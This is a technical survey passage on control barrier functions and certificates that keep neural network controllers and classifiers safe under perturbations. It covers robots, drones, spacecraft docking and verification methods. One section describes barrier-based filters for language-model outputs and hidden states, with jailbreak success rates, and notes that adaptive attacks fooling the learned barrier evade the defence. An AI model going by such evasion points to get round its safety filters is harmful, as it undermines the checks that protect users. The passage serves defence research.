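When the input enters the flow linearly, the method can correct the input itself. In a driving simulation, a car approached and overtook a slower vehicle using 100 distance readings from a noisy laser scanner (lidar). At each step, the method changed the readings just enough for the network to output a safe control. The changed readings have to produce a safe action but need not be more accurate than the originals. The table shows results from 100 test runs, where a negative safety value means a collision.

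| Controller | Path error | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without correction | 0.46 | −17.26 |
| Filter with fixed parameters | 0.96 | 24.60 |
| BarrierNet | 0.34 | 7.69 |
| Invariance propagation | 0.36 | 1.83 |

This guarantee covers only lidar noise, because the barrier used positions and speeds of both vehicles that came from other sensors, such as GPS. Xiao and colleagues also list the method as needing no model of the dynamics. That is true for limits on the network's own output, but in the driving test they derived the output limit from a model of the car.

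### Choosing among projections

Solving a quadratic program at every step takes time, and the solver may fail. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the program with a fixed list of projections. If the proposed control violates a constraint, the paper's network, CAffNet-Lite, projects it onto each constraint's boundary and onto the points where m boundaries meet, where m is the number of control values. It discards every candidate that violates another constraint and outputs the remaining one nearest to the proposed control. If the allowed region is not empty, at least one candidate always remains, because limits on the controls make the region bounded, and a bounded region with flat sides has corners, which are among the candidates.

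With 11 constraints and two control values, there are 11 + 55 = 66 candidates. The count grows as a power of the number of constraints, so the method suits systems with few controls.

The network also learns to move the robot along the boundary. In the robot example, the nearest allowed velocity is (−0.5, 0), but the network could learn to output (−0.5, 0.8), which takes the robot around an obstacle instead of slowing it to a stop in front of it. In one test, an ordinary network with a safety filter added afterwards got stuck between obstacles, while a network trained with the projections took another route.

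Like BarrierNet, the method needs a valid barrier function, the equations of motion and an accurate state, and it learns how strict the condition should be. Zhao and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant if some allowed control always satisfies the learned condition. They assume such a control exists but don't enforce this, and a learned condition that is too strict could rule out every allowed control. The proof doesn't cover errors in the measured state.

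They tested the method on a robot that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Lower costs are better, and the last column is the time to run the test set.

| Controller | Cost | Constraint violations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with a penalty | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 2.67% | 0.44 s |
| Quadratic program, α(h) = 0.1h | 1,095 | 0% | 14.46 s |
| Quadratic program, α(h) = 10h | 379 | 0% | 13.57 s |
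| CAffNet-Lite, learned α | 226 | 0% | 11.30 s |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing α well. Raising a fixed α from 0.1 to 10 reduced the cost by almost two thirds, and learning α reduced it further, although the result varied considerably between training runs (standard deviation 95). Avoiding the quadratic program reduced the running time by only about a sixth.

### Networks that lose energy

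Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, correct nothing at run time. Their network learns to predict how a physical system moves, and its equations have a form that supplies a barrier function:

ż = (J − R)∇H(z) + Gu

Here H is a learned energy, u is an external input such as a motor force, and J, R and G are learned matrices that may depend on z. Because of their forms, J moves the state without changing its energy and R can only remove energy, so energy can rise only through the input.

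Take a valley of H and the region around its lowest point where the energy is below a chosen level. The barrier function h is that level minus the energy, and its rate of change is

ḣ = ∇H·R∇H − (Gᵀ∇H)·u

The first term is the energy lost per unit of time, and the second is the energy the input adds. On the boundary, h cannot fall if the input's size is at most the first term divided by ‖Gᵀ∇H‖. The smallest value of this ratio on the boundary is a radius ρ, and no input signal whose size stays within ρ can push the state out of the region.

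For example, let H = z²/2 and R = G = 1, which gives ż = −z + u. If the region is |z| ≤ 1, the ratio at both ends is 1, so ρ = 1. At z = 1, ż = u − 1, which is never positive for inputs up to 1.

This guarantee covers bounded input perturbations, but ρ limits the whole input, including any perturbation. If ρ = 0.2 and normal operation uses inputs of size 0.15, only 0.05 remains for a perturbation. The guarantee also ensures only that the state stays within a region, which may be large, so the designer still has to check that every state in the region gives an acceptable output.

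The structure alone doesn't ensure a useful radius. If R removes no energy in some directions, ρ can be zero. The radius also shrinks near a saddle between two valleys, where the slope of H vanishes, because the energy loss falls with the square of the slope while the effect of the input falls only linearly. Certifying a radius after training requires finding the smallest ratio on a curved boundary in many dimensions, or computing a lower bound on it. Betteti and colleagues derive such bounds from the shape of H near the lowest point.

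On a three-link pendulum, their network had a prediction error of 0.014 and a normalised radius of 0.2, compared with 0.276 and 0.005 for an earlier energy-based network. On flight data from a small drone, their network had a normalised radius of 0.06 and an error over five seconds of 369, compared with an error of 1,364 for an unconstrained network. On a type of flight missing from the training data, the unconstrained network was more accurate for the first half second, but its error then grew rapidly.

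These guarantees cover the learned model. To extend them to the real drone, engineers would need a proven bound on how much the model and the drone differ. The method can subtract that bound from the energy loss before computing ρ.

| Method | What it changes at run time | What must be known | Guarantee under perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierNet | Control | Safe set, dynamics, state | Covers perturbed observations if the state is accurate and the multipliers do not jump |
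| Invariance propagation | Weights or inputs | Output limits, and every quantity they depend on | Covers inputs that do not enter the limits |
| CAffNet-Lite | Control | Safe set, dynamics, state | None for errors in the state |
| Energy-based network | Nothing | Acceptable outputs | The learned model stays in its region for inputs up to ρ |

### The correct class is unknown at run time

To correct a control, the layer must compute h at the current state. The barrier function for a wall or a speed limit doesn't depend on the network's prediction, so the layer can compute it at run time. A classifier's barrier function is the margin, which depends on the correct label. That label is known during training, but the network has to predict it for a new image.

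Substituting the class with the highest initial score and enforcing its barrier condition can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let z be the margin of class 1 in a two-class network, and suppose that a perturbation makes an image of class 1 start at z = −0.1. The trained flow ż = 0.5 would bring z to 0.4 by time 1, and the network would correctly output class 1. But class 2 has the highest initial score, with margin −z. Its barrier condition with α(h) = h requires ż ≤ −z, so the correction replaces the flow by ż = −z. The state then ends at −0.037, and the network outputs class 2.

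Enforcing the condition for whichever class the network currently predicts would also keep the state in the region where it started, so the flow could never correct a wrong initial prediction.

A classifier can still enforce limits that don't depend on the label. FI-ODE's last layer, for example, keeps the hidden state inside the probability simplex, which is the same set for every image.

### Safe sets learned for language models

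A safe set that another model has learned from examples is an intermediate case between a known physical limit and an unknown label. Several groups use such sets to filter the output of language models. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, apply a barrier filter to a language model's predicted tokens and use a separate model to evaluate the text.

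*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) modifies the hidden state instead. It trains small networks to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses, and uses their scores as barrier functions. When a state violates the condition, the method shifts it with the projection formula, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per token. On Ministral-8B, this reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 51.2% to 0.8%. The training data included all nine attack methods, though with different harmful requests. An attack that was absent from training and adapted to the defence still succeeded in 19.6% of cases, compared with 74% on the undefended model. On Gemma-2-9b, the same attack succeeded in 53% of cases with the defence and 70% without it.

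The barrier theorem explains little of this improvement. With the setting used in these tests, the theorem requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so more than a third of it could remain after 100 tokens. Tran and colleagues say their guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture what is unsafe. An attack that fools the barrier network avoids the correction.

If the learned score's error has a known bound, a safety margin can allow for it. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps a toxicity score at least a chosen distance below its limit. If the score used by the filter differs from the true classifier's by at most 0.03, a margin of 0.1 leaves a true margin of at least 0.07. The filter changes only the first token. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that controlling the first token is enough for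 any function that meets mild assumptions to serve as a barrier. Singh and colleagues' proof applies to an idealised transformer that runs in continuous time, and does not cover the random sampling that deployed models use to choose each token.

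## Networks that steer a physical system from disturbed inputs

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer to one input, a network that steers a vehicle receives a new measurement at every step, and its actions affect the next measurement. Errors can enter at each step and accumulate over a run with no fixed end. The methods below aim to prove that the system stays safe despite these errors, mostly without correcting the network's actions at run time.

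### Measurement errors and disturbances

Let x be the true state of the system, such as a robot's position and speed. The network π, called the policy, turns a measurement of x into an action, and the laws of motion f turn the state and the action into the next state, f(x, π(x)). A disturbance d, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model, changes the next state to f(x, π(x)) + d. A measurement error e instead makes the network act on x + e, so the next state is f(x, π(x + e)).

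The discrete barrier condition becomes robust if it holds for every error up to a size δ. For disturbances, it reads

h(f(x, π(x)) + d) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for all ‖d‖ ≤ δ

and for measurement errors

h(f(x, π(x + e))) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for all ‖e‖ ≤ δ

Both must hold at every true state x with h(x) ≥ 0. The robot doesn't need access to x for this, because the proof covers all such states in advance.

The conditions differ because a disturbance moves the system directly, while a measurement error affects it only through the network's output. Suppose a robot moves along a line, h = x is its distance from a wall in metres, and each step changes x by a tenth of the commanded velocity. To stay at distance r, the network outputs the velocity r − x. If wind pushes the robot 0.1 metres towards the wall at every step, the robot settles 1 metre closer than r, because the network corrects only a tenth of the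 gap per step. If the sensor always reads 0.1 metres too much, the robot settles 0.1 metres closer than r. For the robot to stay safe, r must be at least 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

With a different network, the measurement error can be the greater danger. If a change of 0.01 in the measurement switches the velocity from 1 to −10, the next position changes by 1.1 metres, which is 110 times the error.

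A Lipschitz constant for h replaces the check over every disturbance d. If this constant is L_h, a disturbance of size δ lowers h by at most L_h·δ. So if h is at least L_h·δ at the predicted next state, it is nonnegative at every state within distance δ. For example, with L_h = 3 and δ = 0.01, h must be at least 0.03 at the predicted next state.

Let L_π be the Lipschitz constant of the policy, and L_u the largest factor by which f amplifies a change in the action. By the same argument, a measurement error e moves the next state by at most L_u·L_π·‖e‖, so a certificate for disturbances up to δ also covers measurement errors up to δ/(L_u·L_π). A certificate for measurement errors doesn't cover disturbances in general, because a disturbance such as wind can push the system in directions that no action can.

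Researchers were training networks to handle disturbances before most of the work on classifiers appeared. In *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions in the Presence of Disturbances*, Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2020) trained a network to imitate a controller that satisfies a barrier condition despite disturbances such as wind.

### Reaching a goal despite disturbances

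Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train a policy together with a second network that serves as its certificate. The system must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way, so the certificate combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function. In the sign convention used here, h must be bounded above and satisfy three conditions:

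- h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state;
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- h(y) ≥ h(x) + ε for every state x outside the goal with h(x) ≥ 0, and every y within distance δ of the predicted next state f(x, π(x)).

The third condition is stricter than a barrier condition, which would let h fall. It requires h to rise by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 at every step, whatever the disturbance. So h stays nonnegative until the system reaches the goal, and because h can't rise forever, the system must reach it. For example, if h starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1, ε = 0.01 allows at most 100 steps.

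The training loss has one term for the initial states and one for the rise in h. Wang and colleagues compare three ways to make the rise robust:

- Adversarial training uses PGD to look for the state ŷ with the lowest h within distance δ of the predicted next state, and penalises [ε − (h(ŷ) − h(x))]₊. PGD can miss the worst state.
- The Lipschitz-bound loss requires a larger rise at the predicted next state, with the penalty [ε + L_h·δ − (h(f(x, π(x))) − h(x))]₊. A zero loss proves the robust condition at every sampled x.
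- The Lipschitz penalty leaves the required rise at ε and adds a term that limits L_h to a chosen value τ. If the ordinary condition then holds everywhere, the robust condition holds for every δ below ε/L_h.

The Lipschitz argument fails for the certificate they use. They overwrite h with −0.2 on the unsafe set after training, rather than training it to be negative there, which makes h jump at the edge. Suppose the network's output is 0.5 on both sides of that edge. If the predicted next state is just outside the unsafe set, a tiny disturbance can push the system in and drop h from 0.5 to −0.2, although the network's Lipschitz constant suggests that h hardly changes. The certified bounds they report don't rely on this argument. They come from a verifier that searches for the largest δ at which all three conditions hold, which avoids the problem as long as the verifier checks the overwritten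 function.

### The pendulum and the spacecraft

They tested the methods on two simulated systems. One is an inverted pendulum, described by its angle and angular velocity, which the policy must bring close to upright. The other is a spacecraft that must dock with another in two dimensions, described by two position variables and two velocity variables. The table shows the largest disturbance the verifier could certify, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The "main" columns give the headline results, and the others give the average of five further trials.

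| Training | Pendulum, main | Pendulum, five trials | Docking, main | Docking, five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Lipschitz bound | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 4.6 times. That figure comes from a 460% increase in the bound, from 0.0015 to 0.0084, which makes the new bound 5.6 times the old one. But the ordinarily trained network in that comparison was unusually weak. Over five trials, the best method on each system certified a disturbance about 1.9 times as large as ordinary training did.

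The Lipschitz theorem alone would have certified much smaller disturbances than the verifier did. For docking, ε is 0.01 and the penalty limits the Lipschitz constant to 1 in the ℓ2 norm, which allows up to 2 in the ℓ∞ norm with four variables. The theorem gives a bound of 0.005, less than a third of what the verifier proved. For the pendulum it gives 0.0012, below even the verifier's result for ordinary training. The penalty helps mainly by producing a function that the verifier can certify at larger disturbances.

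To measure success in practice, they ran each controller from 10,000 starting states, with a disturbance computed by PGD at every step. A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 200 steps without entering the unsafe set.

| Training | Pendulum, 0.008 | Pendulum, 0.01 | Docking, 0.03 | Docking, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 39% | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 89% | 51% | 17% |
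| Lipschitz bound | 68% | 69% | 100% | 86% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 100% | 70% | 100% | 83% |

The largest gain was from 41% to 100%, a factor of 2.4. Adversarial training worked best on the pendulum. On docking, it worked poorly at disturbances several times larger than the 0.01 used in training, and at 0.05 it did worse than ordinary training. Every controller succeeded in every run with random disturbances of up to 0.05, so random tests alone would have shown no difference between them.

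The certificates are also fairly tight. With the Lipschitz penalty, the pendulum certificate covers perturbations up to 0.0084, and 30% of runs fail at 0.01. The docking certificate covers perturbations up to 0.0172, and failures first appear between 0.03 and 0.05.

These proofs cover errors in the next state. Wang and colleagues leave measurement errors to future work, but the conversion above shows that their results already cover some of them. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg and takes one-second steps, so changing the thrust by 1 newton changes its velocity by about 0.083 metres per second. A certificate for disturbances of 0.0172 therefore covers any measurement error that changes each thrust by at most about 0.2 newtons, a tenth of the range from −1 to 1. The pendulum is far more sensitive. One unit of torque changes its angular velocity by 8 in a single step, so its certificate covers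 only measurement errors that change the torque by at most about 0.001.

The pendulum's sensitivity also calls into question the definition's assumption that the next state always stays in the region where the conditions apply. That region limits the angular velocity to between −0.7 and 0.7, and one step at full torque can push the velocity far outside that range. A complete proof has to rule this out separately.

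### Searching for counterexamples

A trained h is only a candidate, since a zero loss on sampled states leaves gaps between them. The usual remedy is a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis, which Wang and colleagues also use:

1. Train the policy and the certificate until the loss is zero on all sampled states.
2. Run a verifier that searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
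3. If it finds none, stop, because the certificate is valid.
4. Otherwise add samples from around the violating state, give them extra weight, and go back to step 1.

The loop may never end. In the docking task, training with the Lipschitz constant limited to 0.8 did not finish within 12 hours, but with a limit of 1 it finished in three rounds.

Verification is usually the slow part. For a continuous-time system, the verifier has to bound ḣ = ∇h·f over a region, which requires bounds on the network's gradient as well as its value. General-purpose solvers such as dReal work on the formulas directly and become very slow as the network grows.

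Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the formulas with linear bounds. They bound the network's value in the same way as CROWN and extend the method to its gradient. The remaining difficulty is that ḣ multiplies two uncertain quantities, a gradient a and a velocity b. If a is at least 1 and b is at least 3, then (a − 1)(b − 3) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

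ab ≥ 3a + b − 3

The right side is linear, so its minimum over a triangle is at one of the corners. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in more dimensions, and checks each one for a proof or a counterexample. If it finds neither, it splits the triangle in two across its longest edge and checks each half.

Linear bounds verified barriers for six systems with two to four state variables, taking between 1.66 and 2,147 seconds on an old consumer graphics card. The slowest case needed about three million regions. dReal could verify only two of the networks, taking 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.66 and 5.83 seconds for the linear bounds. These proofs show that at every state, some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition, but they don't show that a particular trained policy chooses such an action, and they don't include disturbances.

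A refutation is more useful than an inconclusive check because the designer then knows to retrain. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact test for networks built from ReLUs. Like the classification margin, such a network is linear on each of many flat-sided pieces and has no gradient where the pieces meet. They prove that the safe set is forward invariant if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 on the part of the boundary within each piece, with ḣ computed from that piece's gradient. This condition has to be checked only for pieces that share more than a corner or an edge with the boundary.

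Of 24 trained barriers for systems with two to six variables, the method verified 17 and showed that the other 7 were invalid as certificates, even though they had been trained for that purpose. Running time rises steeply with the size of the network. For a four-dimensional linear system, it rose from 9.6 for a barrier with 16 neurons to 9,993 for one with 48. The longest run took 31,113, which is more than eight and a half hours if the times are in seconds.

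### Training on whole sets

Some training methods make the separate verifier unnecessary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss from whole sets of states instead of samples. Each set is represented as a zonotope, a centre plus a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, and the method encloses the result of each nonlinear layer in a slightly larger one. The final zonotope contains every value that h takes on the original set.

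In the sign convention used here, the loss adds up three penalties:

- the amount by which the upper bound on h over the unsafe set fails to be negative;
- the amount by which the lower bound on h over the initial set falls below zero;
- the amount by which the lower bound on ḣ fails to be positive on small sets that together cover the boundary h = 0.

The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so each training step covers it again by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the parts where h cannot be zero.

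All three bounds are conservative, so a loss of zero proves that h is a valid certificate. But in B-NODE's training, a loss of zero would show only that the sampled final states satisfy the condition. Loose bounds can keep the loss above zero even when h is valid, but training also pushes the network towards functions for which the bounds are tight.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine variables and trained ten randomly initialised networks for each. Every run produced a valid certificate, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. On an eight-dimensional linear system, set-based training took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL, which searches for counterexamples, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of its runs. FOSSIL was faster on a two-dimensional system with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for set-based training.

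The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network and splitting scheme for each system. In a comparison of twelve combinations, the best one for the exponential system succeeded in 90% of runs, and eight never succeeded. The networks were also tiny, with at most ten hidden neurons, and the laws of motion were fixed, with no disturbances. Including disturbances would require bounding ḣ over all allowed d as well, which would widen the enclosures and make zero loss harder to reach.

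### Training the controller to keep a given set safe

Harapanahalli and Coogan instead keep the safe set fixed and use their check of whole faces to train the controller until the motion points inwards on every face under every allowed disturbance.

The calculation combines the lower and upper limits of the set into one point of a larger system. The signs of that system's rates of change at this point determine the answer. In the test on a line of vehicles, disturbances could change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%. The table shows how the time to set up and train a shared controller grows with the number of vehicles.

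| Vehicles | State variables | Training steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 724 | 43 s |
| 10 | 20 | 725 | 122 s |
| 16 | 32 | 807 | 298 s |
| 22 | 44 | 890 | 672 s |
| 28 | 56 | 1,267 | 1,518 s |

With seven times as many variables, the method takes about 36 times as long, so the time grows much more slowly than the number of grid points would. The time can still grow exponentially with the number of independent disturbances. In the segway test, the method split the range of each of the eleven uncertain parameters in half to get tighter bounds, giving 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations to consider.

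### Systems that preserve order

A system is monotone if raising its starting values or inputs never lowers any of its later values. In a traffic network, for example, starting with more cars on some roads, or letting more cars enter, never leaves any road with fewer cars a minute later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to avoid the growth in the number of states to check.

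They also require the unsafe set to be closed upwards, so that adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe. They prove that if such a system is safe, it has a certificate h that never increases when any state variable increases. A designer can therefore search only networks that have this property by construction, and check whole boxes of states using a few corner points. If any state in a box is safe, its lowest corner is safe too. Every next state from the box is at most the next state from the highest corner under the largest disturbance. So for each box, it is enough to check that if h ≥ 0 at the lowest corner, then h ≥ 0 at that next state.

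For example, suppose 80% of the cars on a road stay there at each step, up to 7.5 new ones arrive, and having more than 40 cars on the road is unsafe. Starting from 40 cars, the next state is at most 0.8 × 40 + 7.5 = 39.5, so this one evaluation proves safety for all starting states from 0 to 40 and all allowed arrivals. For a thousand such roads side by side, one evaluation of the whole system would still be enough.

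The loss penalises violations at these corners, and a loss of zero is again a proof. The method needs only a simulator that it can query at chosen states, not the equations of motion. It certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables against all allowed inflows in 542 seconds. It also found a safe controller for a network of 13,659 oscillators, based on a model of a power grid, in 787 seconds and 13,666 samples, but took almost four hours on a 1,000-variable model of ribosomes moving along a strand.

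The result requires knowing in advance that the system is monotone, which a finite number of simulator queries can't establish. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, the proof must then also hold for states of the larger system that the original never reaches.

### Repairing a certificate

All of these certificates assume a fixed unsafe set. If a new obstacle appears after the robot is in use, the old certificate may no longer be valid. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, change it only near the obstacle. They draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old policy and certificate outside it, and look for new ones inside in three stages:

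1. Keep the policy and adjust only the certificate, by solving a linear program that reuses what the old network has learned.
2. If this fails, adjust the policy and the certificate together inside the box.
3. If this fails too, retrain both from scratch, but only inside the box.

The first stage can't succeed if the old policy drives the robot straight into the obstacle, because no certificate exists for an unsafe policy.

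The ordinary condition requires h after each step to be at least λ times its value before the step, and this limit must also hold when a trajectory crosses the edge of the box and the certificate changes. For instance, if λ = 0.5 and h is at most 0.4 just before trajectories enter, the new certificate must be at least 0.2 at every point of entry. The method computes the possible crossings and checks the limit for trajectories both entering and leaving the box. Multiplying the new certificate by a positive constant doesn't affect its validity, so the method can choose a constant that meets the limit.

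On four test systems with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything failed in most cases, and where it worked, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repair made the controllers safer but reduced their reward by 16.2%.

### What a classifier can use

In some respects a neural ODE classifier is an easier case than a robot. Its flow is part of the network, so there is no gap between the model and the real system. The perturbation enters only once, through the input, and after that only solver errors disturb the state. The Lipschitz step can cover those errors. If each solver step lands within δ of the exact flow, then requiring h ≥ L_h·δ at the exact next state keeps the computed state in the safe set. FI-ODE's proof covers only the exact flow and makes no allowance for solver errors.

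If training required the fixed rise in h of states outside the correct region, it would also set a deadline for reaching that region, which Yang and colleagues' theorem does not. An image that starts at h = −0.5 reaches the region within 20 steps if h rises by at least 0.025 per step. The ordinary barrier condition can then keep it there until the readout.

Other advantages are specific to physical systems. A robot has one safe set and one law of motion, so a single proof covers every run for as long as the robot operates. A classifier needs a separate proof for each test image, because its safe set depends on the label and the states to cover depend on the image. A 19-second check is practical for a robot, which needs it only once, but repeating it for 10,000 images would take more than two days. Monotonicity doesn't help with most images either, because it requires that brightening a pixel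 always move the image towards the same class.

A robot may run indefinitely, so its proof requires a set that no trajectory ever leaves. A classifier has to be right only at time T, so a method such as GAINS can bound the perturbed trajectories up to T and check the scores there, without a barrier function.
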